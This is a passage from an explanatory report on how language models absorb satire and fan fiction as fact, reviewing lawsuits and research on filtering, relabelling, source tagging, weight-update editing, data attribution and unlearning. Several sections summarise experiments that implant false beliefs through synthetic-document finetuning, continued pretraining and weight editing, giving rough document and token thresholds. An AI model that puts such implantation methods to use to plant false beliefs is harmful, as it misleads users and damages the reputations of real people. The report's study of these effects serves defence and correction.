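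Volokh's classification of the American lawsuits supports the same conclusion. Writing for Reason (2026) in June, he distinguished cases of complete hallucination, cases such as Battle's that merge two people, and newer cases in which the AI allegedly overstated accusations made in published documents. One of the newer cases concerns Sergii Grybniak, whom the US financial regulator had charged with securities violations. None of Volokh's categories covers jokes that a model repeated as fact. An early incident also fits the first category, though it never became one of these lawsuits. Browning recounts that in 2023 ChatGPT falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of harassing students and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

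The absence of satire from these cases is moderately good evidence that it isn't a major cause of the falsehoods people sue over. A complaint could easily miss an obscure forum joke, because plaintiffs can't inspect a model's training data and don't have to explain why it was wrong. But someone accused of a serious crime would presumably search for the accusation online and easily find any satirical article with the same story. The cases are also a selective sample, because people sue over false accusations of rape and murder, while satire and fan fiction mostly produce silly quotations and imaginary romances. Those may never reach a court even if models repeat them often.

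The closest known example of a joke that became an accusation is Grok's item claiming that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalized houses with bricks. Thompson could have shown that the item was published and that it falsely accused him of a crime. As a public figure, he would also have had to prove that someone at the company knew the item was false or had serious doubts about it. That anyone did seems unlikely, because Grok generated the headline automatically. The company might have tried to rely on Section 230 because the jokes came from users of X, but those users had joked about missed shots, and Grok added the claim of vandalism.

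## Which changes to data or training make the label count?

A developer can act before its chatbot repeats the Capitol Gull's joke about Senator Quist as fact. It can filter the article out of the training data, rewrite it, mark where it came from, or change how the model learns from it. The evidence for these options is very uneven, and most of it comes from experiments that didn't include satire or fan fiction.

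### Finding the pages to remove

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses to exclude. A developer that knows the Capitol Gull is satirical can drop every page on its site and will hardly ever remove a serious article by mistake. But the list misses copies on other sites. For example, it would have missed the geology company's copy of The Onion's joke about eating rocks.

To catch those copies, the developer needs a classifier that works from the text itself. Simple classifiers learn from examples which words and short phrases are typical of satire or fiction, then score each page. This works fairly well for a short story with an obvious narrator, but less well for deadpan satire, which uses the same vocabulary as the news.

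A language model can also check whether the events are plausible, but this takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write a two- or three-word topic for each training document. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), roughly as much as training their main model. Models of that size also did badly on the test of explaining satire described earlier.

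No one appears to have published error rates for a filter that identifies satire about real people in a pretraining corpus. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) points out that existing filters look for patterns such as spam and toxic language, and were not designed to catch plausible contradictions of known facts.

Satire is also rare, so even a good filter would mostly remove other pages. Suppose a corpus has 400 million pages, and one in a thousand is satire or fiction about a real person. A filter that catches 90 percent of these removes 360,000 pages. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other pages, it removes about 4 million of them, so about 92 percent of the pages it deletes are mistakes.

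Losing 1 percent of a corpus would not hurt a model much overall. But the filter would be most likely to wrongly remove true stories about odd events and light-hearted profiles of politicians, because they look most like satire. Those profiles could also teach a model what Quist is really like. A language model could recheck the flagged pages, which make up about 1.1 percent of this corpus. At the rate Gao and colleagues report, that might take 16 GPU-hours, instead of 1,500 for the whole corpus. This second check could restore many serious pages, but it could not find the satire that the first filter missed.

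A filter for all fiction would be easier to build, at the price of what novels teach a model about people's thoughts and intentions.

### How many copies are left

A filter removes a share of the copies of a joke, but what the model absorbs may depend on how many remain. A filter that catches 90 percent leaves 500 copies of a joke that had 5,000, and 5,000 copies of a joke that had 50,000. In the finetuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By that standard, the filter would keep the model from believing the first joke but could easily fail on the second.

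The 90 percent figure also doesn't show that the filter catches some kinds of copies more often than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 copies carry a label, and the filter catches 98 percent of those but only 40 percent of the unlabelled retellings. That leaves 20 labelled copies and 2,400 unlabelled ones. The model then trains on fewer copies of the joke, but almost all of them lack any sign that it is a joke.

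The threshold from finetuning may not apply to pretraining. A joke would be a much smaller share of the pretraining data, and a lot of other training would follow it, so it might take more copies to have the same effect.

Other experiments found effects with far less text. Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 simple facts. When every text gave the false answer, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per fact. Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million tokens per claim. The two measures are not equivalent, since a model can assign a short false answer a higher probability than the true one without using it in other tasks. Still, 500 leftover copies of a 500-token article contain 250,000 tokens, which is far more than Churina and colleagues needed per fact and well below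 what Slocum and colleagues needed.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch only on biographies of invented people and estimated how much information the models stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, a model stored about two bits per weight. With 100 exposures it still stored about one bit per weight, so it had learned a great deal from far fewer than 2,000 texts per fact.

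Mixing in useless text made rare facts much harder to learn. With seven parts of junk to one part of useful text, the model's capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. The capacity fell by a factor of 3 for facts that appeared 300 times, and by 1.5 for those that appeared 600 times. These models would therefore still learn quite well from a joke with 500 copies left in the data. Web corpora contain a far higher share of unrelated text, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they are a reason not to treat 500 copies as safe.

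### Rewriting the joke as a joke

A developer could keep the article but reword it so that the label is part of the claim. Where the original quotes Quist as saying "I only vote on bills I can lift," the rewritten page would read, "The satirical Capitol Gull invented a line in which Quist says she only votes on bills she can lift." The label then survives text extraction and deduplication, and a cut between two training sequences is unlikely to separate it from the claim. Rewriting also suits fan fiction about real people, because it can mark a singer's love affair as invented and leave the true tour dates unchanged.

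Direct evidence on this is scarce, and related results are only partly encouraging. In the alias experiment, changing "is" to "is not" had a limited effect. Slocum and colleagues tried longer disclaimers that identified exactly which claims were false, but these failed when the claims were plausible. However, the documents under those disclaimers still asserted the claims. A rewritten article never does, and it gives the model a different fact to learn, that the Capitol Gull made up the line.

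The rewriting itself need not cost much. Slocum and colleagues put the price of 20 million tokens of synthetic documents at about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. At those rates, rewriting the 1.9 percent of the open 200-billion-token corpus that is creative writing would cost about $15,000 with the first model or $3,000 with the second. Rewriting the whole corpus would cost $800,000 or $160,000, so it helps to identify the creative writing first.

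Mistakes could be the bigger problem. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests a method that rewrites finetuning answers for a different purpose, to remove claims the model does not already know. The method prompts the original model with five questions about each claim, samples two answers to each question, and checks whether the answers support the claim.

One training answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the universe's matter. The model instead gave its share of all mass and energy, 27 percent, all ten times, and the method deleted the correct figure. Another training answer correctly attributed some lyrics to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The model attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the method replaced the answer with a refusal.

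The method was designed to make both deletions, but they show the danger of using a model's memory to decide what is true. A rewriter that marked unfamiliar claims as invented would label many true facts about little-known people, such as a county official or a dentist, as fiction. To identify fiction, it would need outside evidence, such as the site's name or an archive's tags. For fan fiction, it would also need to know which details are real.

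### Outnumbering the false account

Adding true accounts gives the model a competing answer but leaves the joke in the data. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false texts about 52 facts from subjects such as zoology, geography and chemistry. A false text might give the tiger, instead of the cheetah, as the fastest animal. The texts imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, academic writing and social media.

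When 10 percent of the texts were false, 5 to 9 percent of the models' answers were false. This rose to 27 to 33 percent with equal numbers of true and false texts, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent of the texts were false. Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither version. If 30 percent of answers are false and 30 percent match neither version, the belief rate as defined earlier is 30/70, or about 43 percent. So with a balanced mixture, the answers that matched either version were split fairly evenly between true and false.

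The models had an advantage because they already knew about cheetahs. The small models that Krestnikov trained from scratch had no such knowledge, and they showed no clear preference when half of the solutions were correct and half followed one false rule. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false version in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent, which is more than its share of the data in both cases.

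Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with Wikipedia text altered by consistent substitution, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original version of new paragraphs 46 to 49 percent of the time. A claim about what Quist said is closer to this case than to the question about the fastest animal, because the model probably has no prior knowledge of what Quist said.

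The style of the true account also matters. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two sets of details, such as birth date and university, each written in a different style. The model chose the newspaper version over the version written like a novel in 63.9 percent of tests, and over the social media version in 60.7 percent. It chose the newspaper version over the novel version in 80 percent of tests on birth dates, but in only 55 percent of tests on employers. It still favored the newspaper version over the novel version when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel.

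A serious report about a singer would therefore have a modest advantage over a fan story, but probably none over an article in the Capitol Gull, which is also written in a newspaper style.

Combining true accounts with a filter can make a large difference. Suppose there are 5,000 copies of the joke and 5,000 serious texts about how Quist chooses which bills to vote on. The filter removes 90 percent of the jokes and wrongly removes 20 percent of the serious texts, so the false share falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, that drop would cut false answers from around 30 percent to under 10 percent. But if there are 50,000 copies of the joke, the filter leaves 5,000 of them and 4,000 serious texts, so the joke is still in the majority.

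For most invented quotations, those serious texts do not exist. Someone would have to write them, for example as fact checks explaining that the Gull invented the line and describing Quist's voting record. A developer can do this for a famous joke, but hardly for every joke about every local politician. The developer also has to get the facts right, because the model would be trained on thousands of consistent copies of any mistake.

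### Tagging every document with its source

A developer can attach source tags without deciding which pages are satirical. Gao and colleagues used web addresses as tags, then left them out for the last tenth of training to prepare the model for ordinary questions, which come without an address.

A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on a set of ten general benchmarks as a standard model trained on 240 billion. Most web corpora already include the addresses, so the method takes almost no extra work. Random strings worked as well as the addresses, so the benefit evidently came from marking which documents shared a source rather than from the meaning of the names. Tagging only the most common 2 percent of addresses gave a smaller improvement, which indicates that tagging obscure sites also helped. The method may therefore work for a small satirical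 site that is otherwise unfamiliar to the model.

After training, the researchers could also influence answers by putting an address before the question. On a common-sense test, the tagged model got 54.7 percent right with no address, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent with the address of the message board 4chan. A developer could likewise put a reliable site's address before a question about Quist. That should make the model less likely to answer as if it were continuing satire, but it would not help if the model had already learned the joke as a fact.

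Allen-Zhu and Li tagged the useful text instead of the junk. They mixed seven parts junk with one part useful biographies and put a special token in front of every biography. At 100 exposures, the token shrank the junk's effect on the model's capacity to store knowledge from a 20-fold reduction to a 2-fold one, although they never told the model what the token meant. A developer could similarly mark encyclopedias and established newspapers, which are much easier to list than all the places where a joke might appear.

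Neither study tested false claims about people. Gao and colleagues introduce their method with the example of Apple's head, Tim Cook, who appears online in both biographies and jokes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore", but they do not test whether the model learned the jokes as facts. Their closest test is TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, on which the tagged model scored 38.5 percent and the standard one 35.2. Chance could explain the difference, because each model was trained only once and the test has fewer than 1,000 questions. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of invented people and measured how much the model remembered about them, not whether it could tell true claims from false ones.

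A tag probably makes a model treat the Capitol Gull as unreliable only if other documents contradict the Gull. Li and colleagues attributed some biographies to made-up newspapers, using phrases such as "According to" and the newspaper's name, and varied how many unattributed biographies agreed with each paper. The model had almost no preference between the papers when they had equal support. When most of the unattributed biographies agreed with one paper, the model preferred that paper's version even for people who had no such supporting texts. Tags and true accounts may therefore work better together, since fact checks of some of the Gull's jokes could lead a model to discount the others.

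Training settings matter too. In Sutradhar and Roger's short comparison of learning rates, the low rate kept tagged claims out of untagged answers but still produced as much belief in those claims as the higher rates when the tag was present. In the grammar experiments in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, labels were a disadvantage for short prompts but not for longer ones.

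If the last tenth of training includes untagged copies of the Gull's articles, the model may learn their stories as fact despite the earlier tags. Leaving known satire out of that tenth would be an easy precaution, though Gao and colleagues did not test it.

### Editing the weight updates

Penman's method, called Goggles, changes what the model learns from the documents without changing the documents themselves. A model can recognize fiction when the prompt identifies it, so Goggles uses such a model to train a set of small networks. These networks then edit another model's weight updates during training.

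The process starts with a teacher, the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Its prompt identifies a document as fictional, sets the document's invented claim beside the real facts, and includes its main paragraph and a question. The teacher has to answer as if from memory, without phrases such as "according to the passage". Asked about Crysolene-7, an invented material, the teacher repeats the invented details but adds that neither the material nor its discoverer exists. Penman stores the probabilities behind these answers.

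The student is the same model with a new adapter, the small trainable correction described earlier. It trains on the document without a label and never sees the teacher's prompt. For each batch of text, ordinary training calculates a gradient g. The Goggles module calculates a correction r from the adapter's inputs, its gradient and its current output, and adds it before the weights change. Leaving out details of the optimizer, the step is

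new weights = old weights − η(g + r)

where η is the learning rate.

After a few such steps, Penman compares the student with the teacher. The student gets the same question with nothing else in its prompt, and the comparison measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 0.95 and "real" 0.05. A student that gives "fictional" 0.1 and "real" 0.9 has a KL of about 2.4. If it gives "fictional" 0.9 and "real" 0.1, the KL is 0.02.

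A module trained on this comparison alone might make the student call everything fictional. Penman therefore adds a second KL term, which penalizes the student for answering about 1,500 unrelated questions differently from the original model. The module is trained to minimize the sum of the two KL terms.

Calculating how each correction affects a long training run would take too much memory, so Penman lets the student train for 20 steps at a time, then replays two three-step stretches to work out how the module should change. The student's runs start at 20 steps and gradually lengthen to up to 300. The longer runs matter because a module trained only on 20-step runs ruined the model in a longer one, cutting its TruthfulQA score to 0.12.

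The module practises on about 40,000 synthetic documents covering 4,000 subjects, and on four larger sets of existing documents. Some of the synthetic documents make false claims about real things, and others are about invented things. After 700 rounds, Penman freezes the module, which can then edit training on new documents without a teacher, questions or labels. The finished adapter works like any other, without the module.

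### What Goggles achieved

Penman tested two versions. In one, the teacher treats the documents as fiction. In the other, it attributes them to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The table gives the resisted rates for both and, for comparison, for a related method called in-context distillation. Ordinary finetuning on labelled documents had reached a rate of at most 0.22.

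| Resisted rate | Goggles, fiction | Goggles, Redwood | In-context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Invented dentist | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Invented novelists | 0.89 | 0.93 | Not tested |
| Mixed invented entities | 0.94 | 0.98 | Not tested |

The fiction version averages 0.88. Penman's summary gives about 91 percent, which is closer to the average over both versions. In the two long runs, resistance rose early and stayed high until the end.

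The model trained on the Redwood version comes closest to learning a label in the full sense, because it can report where a claim came from. When every question assumed that the invented dentist existed, 79 percent of the resisting answers named the source. On the more varied questions about Sheeran, only 10 percent did. Late in the runs, the model never mentioned Redwood when answering neutral questions. A model that treated the Quist story the same way would attribute the line about lifting bills to the Capitol Gull if a user asked whether she said it, and would leave the line out of a summary of her career.

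The model seems to have kept its other abilities. After the Sheeran run, it scored 0.70 on TruthfulQA, the same as the original model. It scored 0.46 on a set of difficult science questions, and the original scored 0.43, a difference within the margin of error. Penman also checked the model's answers about real facts surrounding the invented subjects. These drifted by 0.003 with ordinary finetuning, 0.007 with the fiction version and 0.033 with the Redwood version, so a more specific frame spread slightly to true facts.

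### Cost and limits of the method

Training one module took about 12 hours on 16 chips, or 190 GPU-hours, including about 15 percent for evaluation. A company could afford that, but the module works only for one model, one adapter design and one frame. A developer that wanted answers to name the Capitol Gull, a satirical site, would have to train another module, and one more for each additional site. A general fiction frame avoids this extra training but makes the answers less informative.

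All the results come from adapters on a single model with 8 billion weights. Penman leaves open whether the method would work on larger models, when training all of a model's weights, or during pretraining, when satire normally enters the training data. The margins of error cover only the variation from reshuffling the documents for one trained module, and training a second module from scratch might give different results.

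The learning rate is another weakness. Penman reports that the frame does not take hold when the student trains at a lower rate than the module practised with. Yet the two long runs worked at a tenth of the module's rate. Many small steps may be able to replace a few large ones, which would make a short run at a low rate the risky combination, but Penman did not test this systematically.

The edited adapters can also stretch an input much more than an ordinary adapter trained on the same data. Their maximum stretch averaged 43, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary adapter, and almost all of the change was in one direction. Capping the stretch at 3.35 kept resistance as high as before, at 0.98 for Sheeran and 0.78 for the dentist, and did not visibly harm other abilities, so the cap is probably worth including.

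Sheeran is the only real person in the four tests, and the Olympic story is absurd. The module's practice documents included false claims about real things, so the result may extend to other people. But a mundane claim about a little-known politician would better test what models learn from satire and fan fiction.

### In-context distillation

In-context distillation uses the same kind of teacher without the module. The student trains on the documents and, in the same run, on questions about them, for which it has to match the answers of a teacher that knows they are fiction. Its loss is

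loss on the documents + β × KL on the questions

where β sets the weight of the second part. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked about equally well.

On the two sets where Penman tried both, this simpler method did at least as well as the fiction version of Goggles. It scored 0.95 on Sheeran and 1.00 on the dentist in the main results table. An appendix gives 0.90 for the simpler method on Sheeran, and 0.90 instead of 0.94 for Goggles. These small differences don't change the comparison, but they make the second decimal place unreliable.

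Distillation needs separate questions and teacher's answers for every subject. Penman estimated that the 74 novelists and other invented entities would have required about 1,000 questions, so did not run distillation on them. A developer dealing with a few widely repeated jokes might still prefer distillation because it avoids the 190 GPU-hours of preparation. A module that works on any document is more practical for a fan-fiction archive with thousands of subjects.

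The success of distillation also helps explain why ordinary labels fail. In the "pretend" experiment, the model learned to give the false answers only when playing a role. In distillation, the student learns directly how to answer an unlabelled question about the story. In the notation used earlier, the second part of the loss acts on P(C | Q), which ordinary training on a labelled article does not directly constrain.

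### Someone still has to choose the documents

Goggles does not detect fiction, so a developer would have to decide whether to apply it to each page in its corpus. In the long runs, Penman applied it only to the documents with invented claims and trained the model on the ordinary web texts in the usual way. Errors would do more harm than they do with a filter. If a filter wrongly deletes a serious report about Quist, the model loses one source of information, whereas applying Goggles to that report would teach the model that its contents are invented.

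The filter in the earlier example would be far too crude for this, since 92 percent of the pages it flagged were harmless. For 95 percent of flagged pages to be real satire or fiction, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one serious page in 21,000. A list of known satirical sites and tagged archives might be that accurate, but it would again miss the unlabelled copies. Fan fiction is also difficult because a story's true details pass through the module along with the invented ones. The model's existing knowledge hardly suffered in Penman's tests, but the tests did not cover true facts that the model first encounters in a story.

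## How can a false claim be traced and corrected in a finished model?

Filters, tags and edited weight updates all have to be applied before or during training, but people usually discover a false claim later, when a chatbot repeats it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Senator Quist receives $5,000 from a gym chain called Iron Aisle for every bill she lifts. The right repair depends on where the claim came from. The model could have made it up, confused Quist with someone else, or misread a page that its search found. It could also have absorbed the joke in training, and the Capitol Gull's article is an obvious possible source.

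### Why rarely mentioned facts invite invention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation doesn't require any false text in the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, all 365 dates look about equally plausible, but the model has learned that sentences about birthdays contain a date. Researchers can estimate how many facts are missing from the training data by counting those that appear in it exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

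For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, is small if the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. If there are 100 million examples and a fifth of them state one-off facts, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes the earlier version of this result in similar terms. Under its assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the combined probability of the facts missing from the training data.

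*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that models were less likely, on average, to hallucinate when a question's wording was common in their training data.

The bound applies to a model before post-training, which could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess would lose 6 points on average.

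The theory explains invented dates and thesis titles better than invented accusations. Most senators have no arrangement with a gym, and a model can learn that pattern, so it should easily answer "none that I know of" when asked about Quist. The proof also assumes that the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as a separate cause, "garbage in, garbage out", and fiction absorbed as fact belongs in that category. They note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but a developer is unlikely to have trained a model against an obscure joke about one senator.

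### Two people in one biography

A model can produce a false account of someone by combining facts about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley, whom a Llama 2 model described as born in 1936 and dead in 1970. The Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was a different man, in American football.

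Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages, and asked models to write a biography from five retrieved passages. The passages' titles often included a label such as "(Swimmer)", but four open models still tended to merge people who shared a name. A common fact-checking method that verifies each statement separately gave the Hanley biography a perfect score. When human annotators checked each biography against a single person, the scores of the two open models they examined fell by 8 to 16 percent. ChatGPT handled shared names better. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

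The models in this experiment were given the pages, so confusion and misreading can overlap. A model can also mix people up when answering from memory.

### Telling the causes apart

Four checks can narrow down the cause. The table gives the result to expect from each, though real cases will be less tidy.

| Cause | Search turned off | Reworded questions in new conversations | Request for a source | Search of the training data |
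|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Claim may remain | Details vary | No source, or one that doesn't exist | Nothing states the claim |
| Confusion | Claim may remain | Details fit another person | Possibly a real page about that person | The claim appears under another name |
| Misread page | Claim disappears | Details match the page only when search is on | The page itself | Possibly nothing |
| Absorbed fiction | Claim remains | Details match the story | Often no source, or a wrong one | The story or its retellings |

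For the Iron Aisle claim, the investigator first turns search off and opens a new conversation, because the old one still contains the claim. If the claim disappears, the investigator checks the links in the original answer. If it remains, the model can produce it from its weights, although a search may also have found the article.

The next question should leave out the accusation, as in "What outside income does Senator Quist have?", because "Does Quist take money from gyms?" could lead the model to agree. It also helps to ask about a senator who doesn't exist. If the model names a corporate sponsor for that senator too, both answers are probably made up. Suppose instead that it names Iron Aisle for Quist and answers that it has no record of the other senator.

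When asked for a source, the model cites a newspaper report that does not exist. This is only weak evidence that the model invented the claim, because a model that learned the claim from a joke may also make up a source. In the alias experiment described earlier, the researchers found no sign that the model had stored which tag a definition carried. A correct reference to the Capitol Gull would be much more informative, because the model would be unlikely to guess it.

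Suppose four of five new conversations give $5,000. The chance of exactly this result is 26 percent if the model absorbed the joke and gives this figure 60 percent of the time, and 0.003 percent if the model is guessing and gives it one time in 20. But $5,000 is a round number, and a guessing model might give it 30 percent of the time. That raises the chance under guessing to 2.8 percent, so the result is only about nine times as likely under absorption. The recurring name "Iron Aisle" is better evidence than the amount.

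Even if the model answers consistently, it may be confusing Quist with another politician whom Iron Aisle really did pay. The investigator therefore searches for the details without Quist's name. If the only matches are the Gull's article and its retellings, the best explanation is that the model absorbed the claim from them. The investigator can also ask a model whose training ended before the article appeared. If that model also names Iron Aisle, the article can't be the original source.

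### Matching the text

Searching the training data is the hardest step. The Allen Institute for AI built OLMoTrace to do this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool matches a model's answer against 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

The system uses an index of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that follows it. This puts every occurrence of a phrase together, so the system can find them all without reading the whole collection. It looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the collection, keeps the most distinctive ones and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

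In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the line there. The line is well known from a *Hobbit* film, so the model could have seen it on many other pages, and the words are ordinary enough that it could have put them together itself. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer. Similarly, a matching article about Quist would prove that the model could have learned the claim there, but the model might have forgotten that article and learned the claim from a blog.

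Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. The tool would probably also miss a blog post that retold the Quist joke in new words.

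### Estimating influence

Establishing a cause means asking whether the model would have given a different answer if a document had been missing from its training data. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. In simplified form,

influence = g_Q · H⁻¹ g_D

where g_D is the document's gradient, the direction in which the document pushes the weights, and g_Q is the gradient for the answer. Without H, this is the same product of gradients that helped explain the alias experiment. H describes how steeply the average training loss rises when the weights move in each direction. Where it rises steeply, the rest of the data holds the weights in place, and removing one document changes little.

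In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a version of this called TrackStar to a Google model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. They compared it with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated a fact. But one more training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer over 2.5 times as much as a step on one chosen by BM25. The passage that most affects the model's answer is therefore often not one that states the claim.

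Some of the influential passages only share a name with the question. When asked in which city a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may be guessing from an association between names and countries.

The TrackStar researchers also traced 1,592 answers that their scoring had marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of these, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the answer, and many of those answers were defensible, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Only 7.1 percent of the passages retrieved for wrong answers supported them. Far more were partial matches, which suggests that the model was often guessing from incomplete information. This is some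 evidence that wrong answers usually don't come from a page that states them. But the questions covered plain facts, such as where a person died, and TrackStar may have missed relevant pages, so the result doesn't show how often models learn fiction as fact.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such methods by training small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then picked facts that only the model with the full data had learned, and checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences highly. At best, 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves. For one method, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half.

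Removing the sentences often didn't remove the fact, either. Among facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the share the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model can presumably infer a well-known fact from other text. Its learning of an invented payment to Quist should depend more on the pages that mention the payment, although the experiment did not test false claims.

Influence functions also assume that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. Newer methods take different approaches. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues train the model slightly towards and away from an answer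 and measure which training texts it then predicts better or worse. They report that this outperforms earlier methods on measures of influence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the model's internal components, rather than its answers, to training data.

Outsiders can't use these methods on a closed commercial model. Text matching requires the full training data, and the gradient methods also require the weights. The company has both, but the work is expensive. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages is 87 terabytes, and at the same size per document, an index for OLMo's data would be about 750 terabytes. An outsider investigating the Iron Aisle claim can search the live web and Common Crawl. This might show that the article was available for training, but not that the company used it.

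### Correcting the claim in the prompt

If the model invented the payments, there is no stored claim to delete, so the developer has to make the model more likely to answer "I don't know." If it misread a page, the developer has to fix the search system. To correct absorption, or confusion that comes from the weights, the developer has to change what the model outputs from memory.

The easiest change is an instruction in the system prompt that Quist receives no money from gyms. Slocum and colleagues tested system prompts for the opposite purpose, to make a model accept a false claim. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. Even with that prompt, the model often dropped the claim when challenged, apparently because its weights still held the true answer. In Quist's case the weights hold the false answer, so the model might return to it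 if a user insists that the payments are real.

The comparison is inexact because the second model, which argued against the implanted claims, was right and could point to real contradictions. A user who defends the Iron Aisle story has no such evidence, so a true instruction may withstand argument better than a false one did.

Instructions also take up space: at 30 tokens each, corrections for 100,000 people would add 3 million tokens to every conversation. A developer could instead look up a correction only when the person's name comes up, but this still depends on the model following the correction.

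### Editing the weights

Direct editing changes a stored association without further training on documents. For example, AlphaEdit can make a model output that France's capital is Rome by adjusting a table of weights so that the model's internal representation of France leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

Slocum and colleagues broke their longer false accounts into single statements of this form. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a claim without forming a coherent belief, and adding more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help. The wording was part of the problem, because a short statement such as "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, while a longer one makes the representation less precise.

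An edit might therefore work for a simple error about a person, such as a wrong birthplace. An accusation is harder to correct because it has no obvious replacement. "Iron Aisle pays Quist" can't become "Iron Aisle pays someone else". The model would also have to stop using the claim when it writes a biography of Quist or discusses her ethics record.

These experiments implanted falsehoods rather than removing them, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections. Removing a false claim could be easier, since the truth fits better with everything else the model has learned. It could also be harder if the model learned the joke from many different retellings and an edit changes only some of the ways it uses the claim.

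Finetuning on synthetic documents was the most effective way to implant a claim, so it might also work for corrections. But the model may then bring the subject up where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model that had learned a false account of the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Thousands of documents denying that Iron Aisle pays Quist could similarly make the model mention gyms whenever her name comes up. The precautions described earlier, ordinary web text and a meaningless tag, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

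### Unlearning facts about a person

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain texts. One common approach partly runs training in reverse, by minimizing

−(loss on the texts to forget) + λ × (loss on the texts to keep)

The first part makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted texts, and the second protects its other abilities. The number λ sets the balance between them.

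Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, had a model memorize details such as birth years and postcodes for 400 invented people, then tried five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model typically answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but auditors with full access to it could recover up to 97 percent of the postcodes it was meant to forget.

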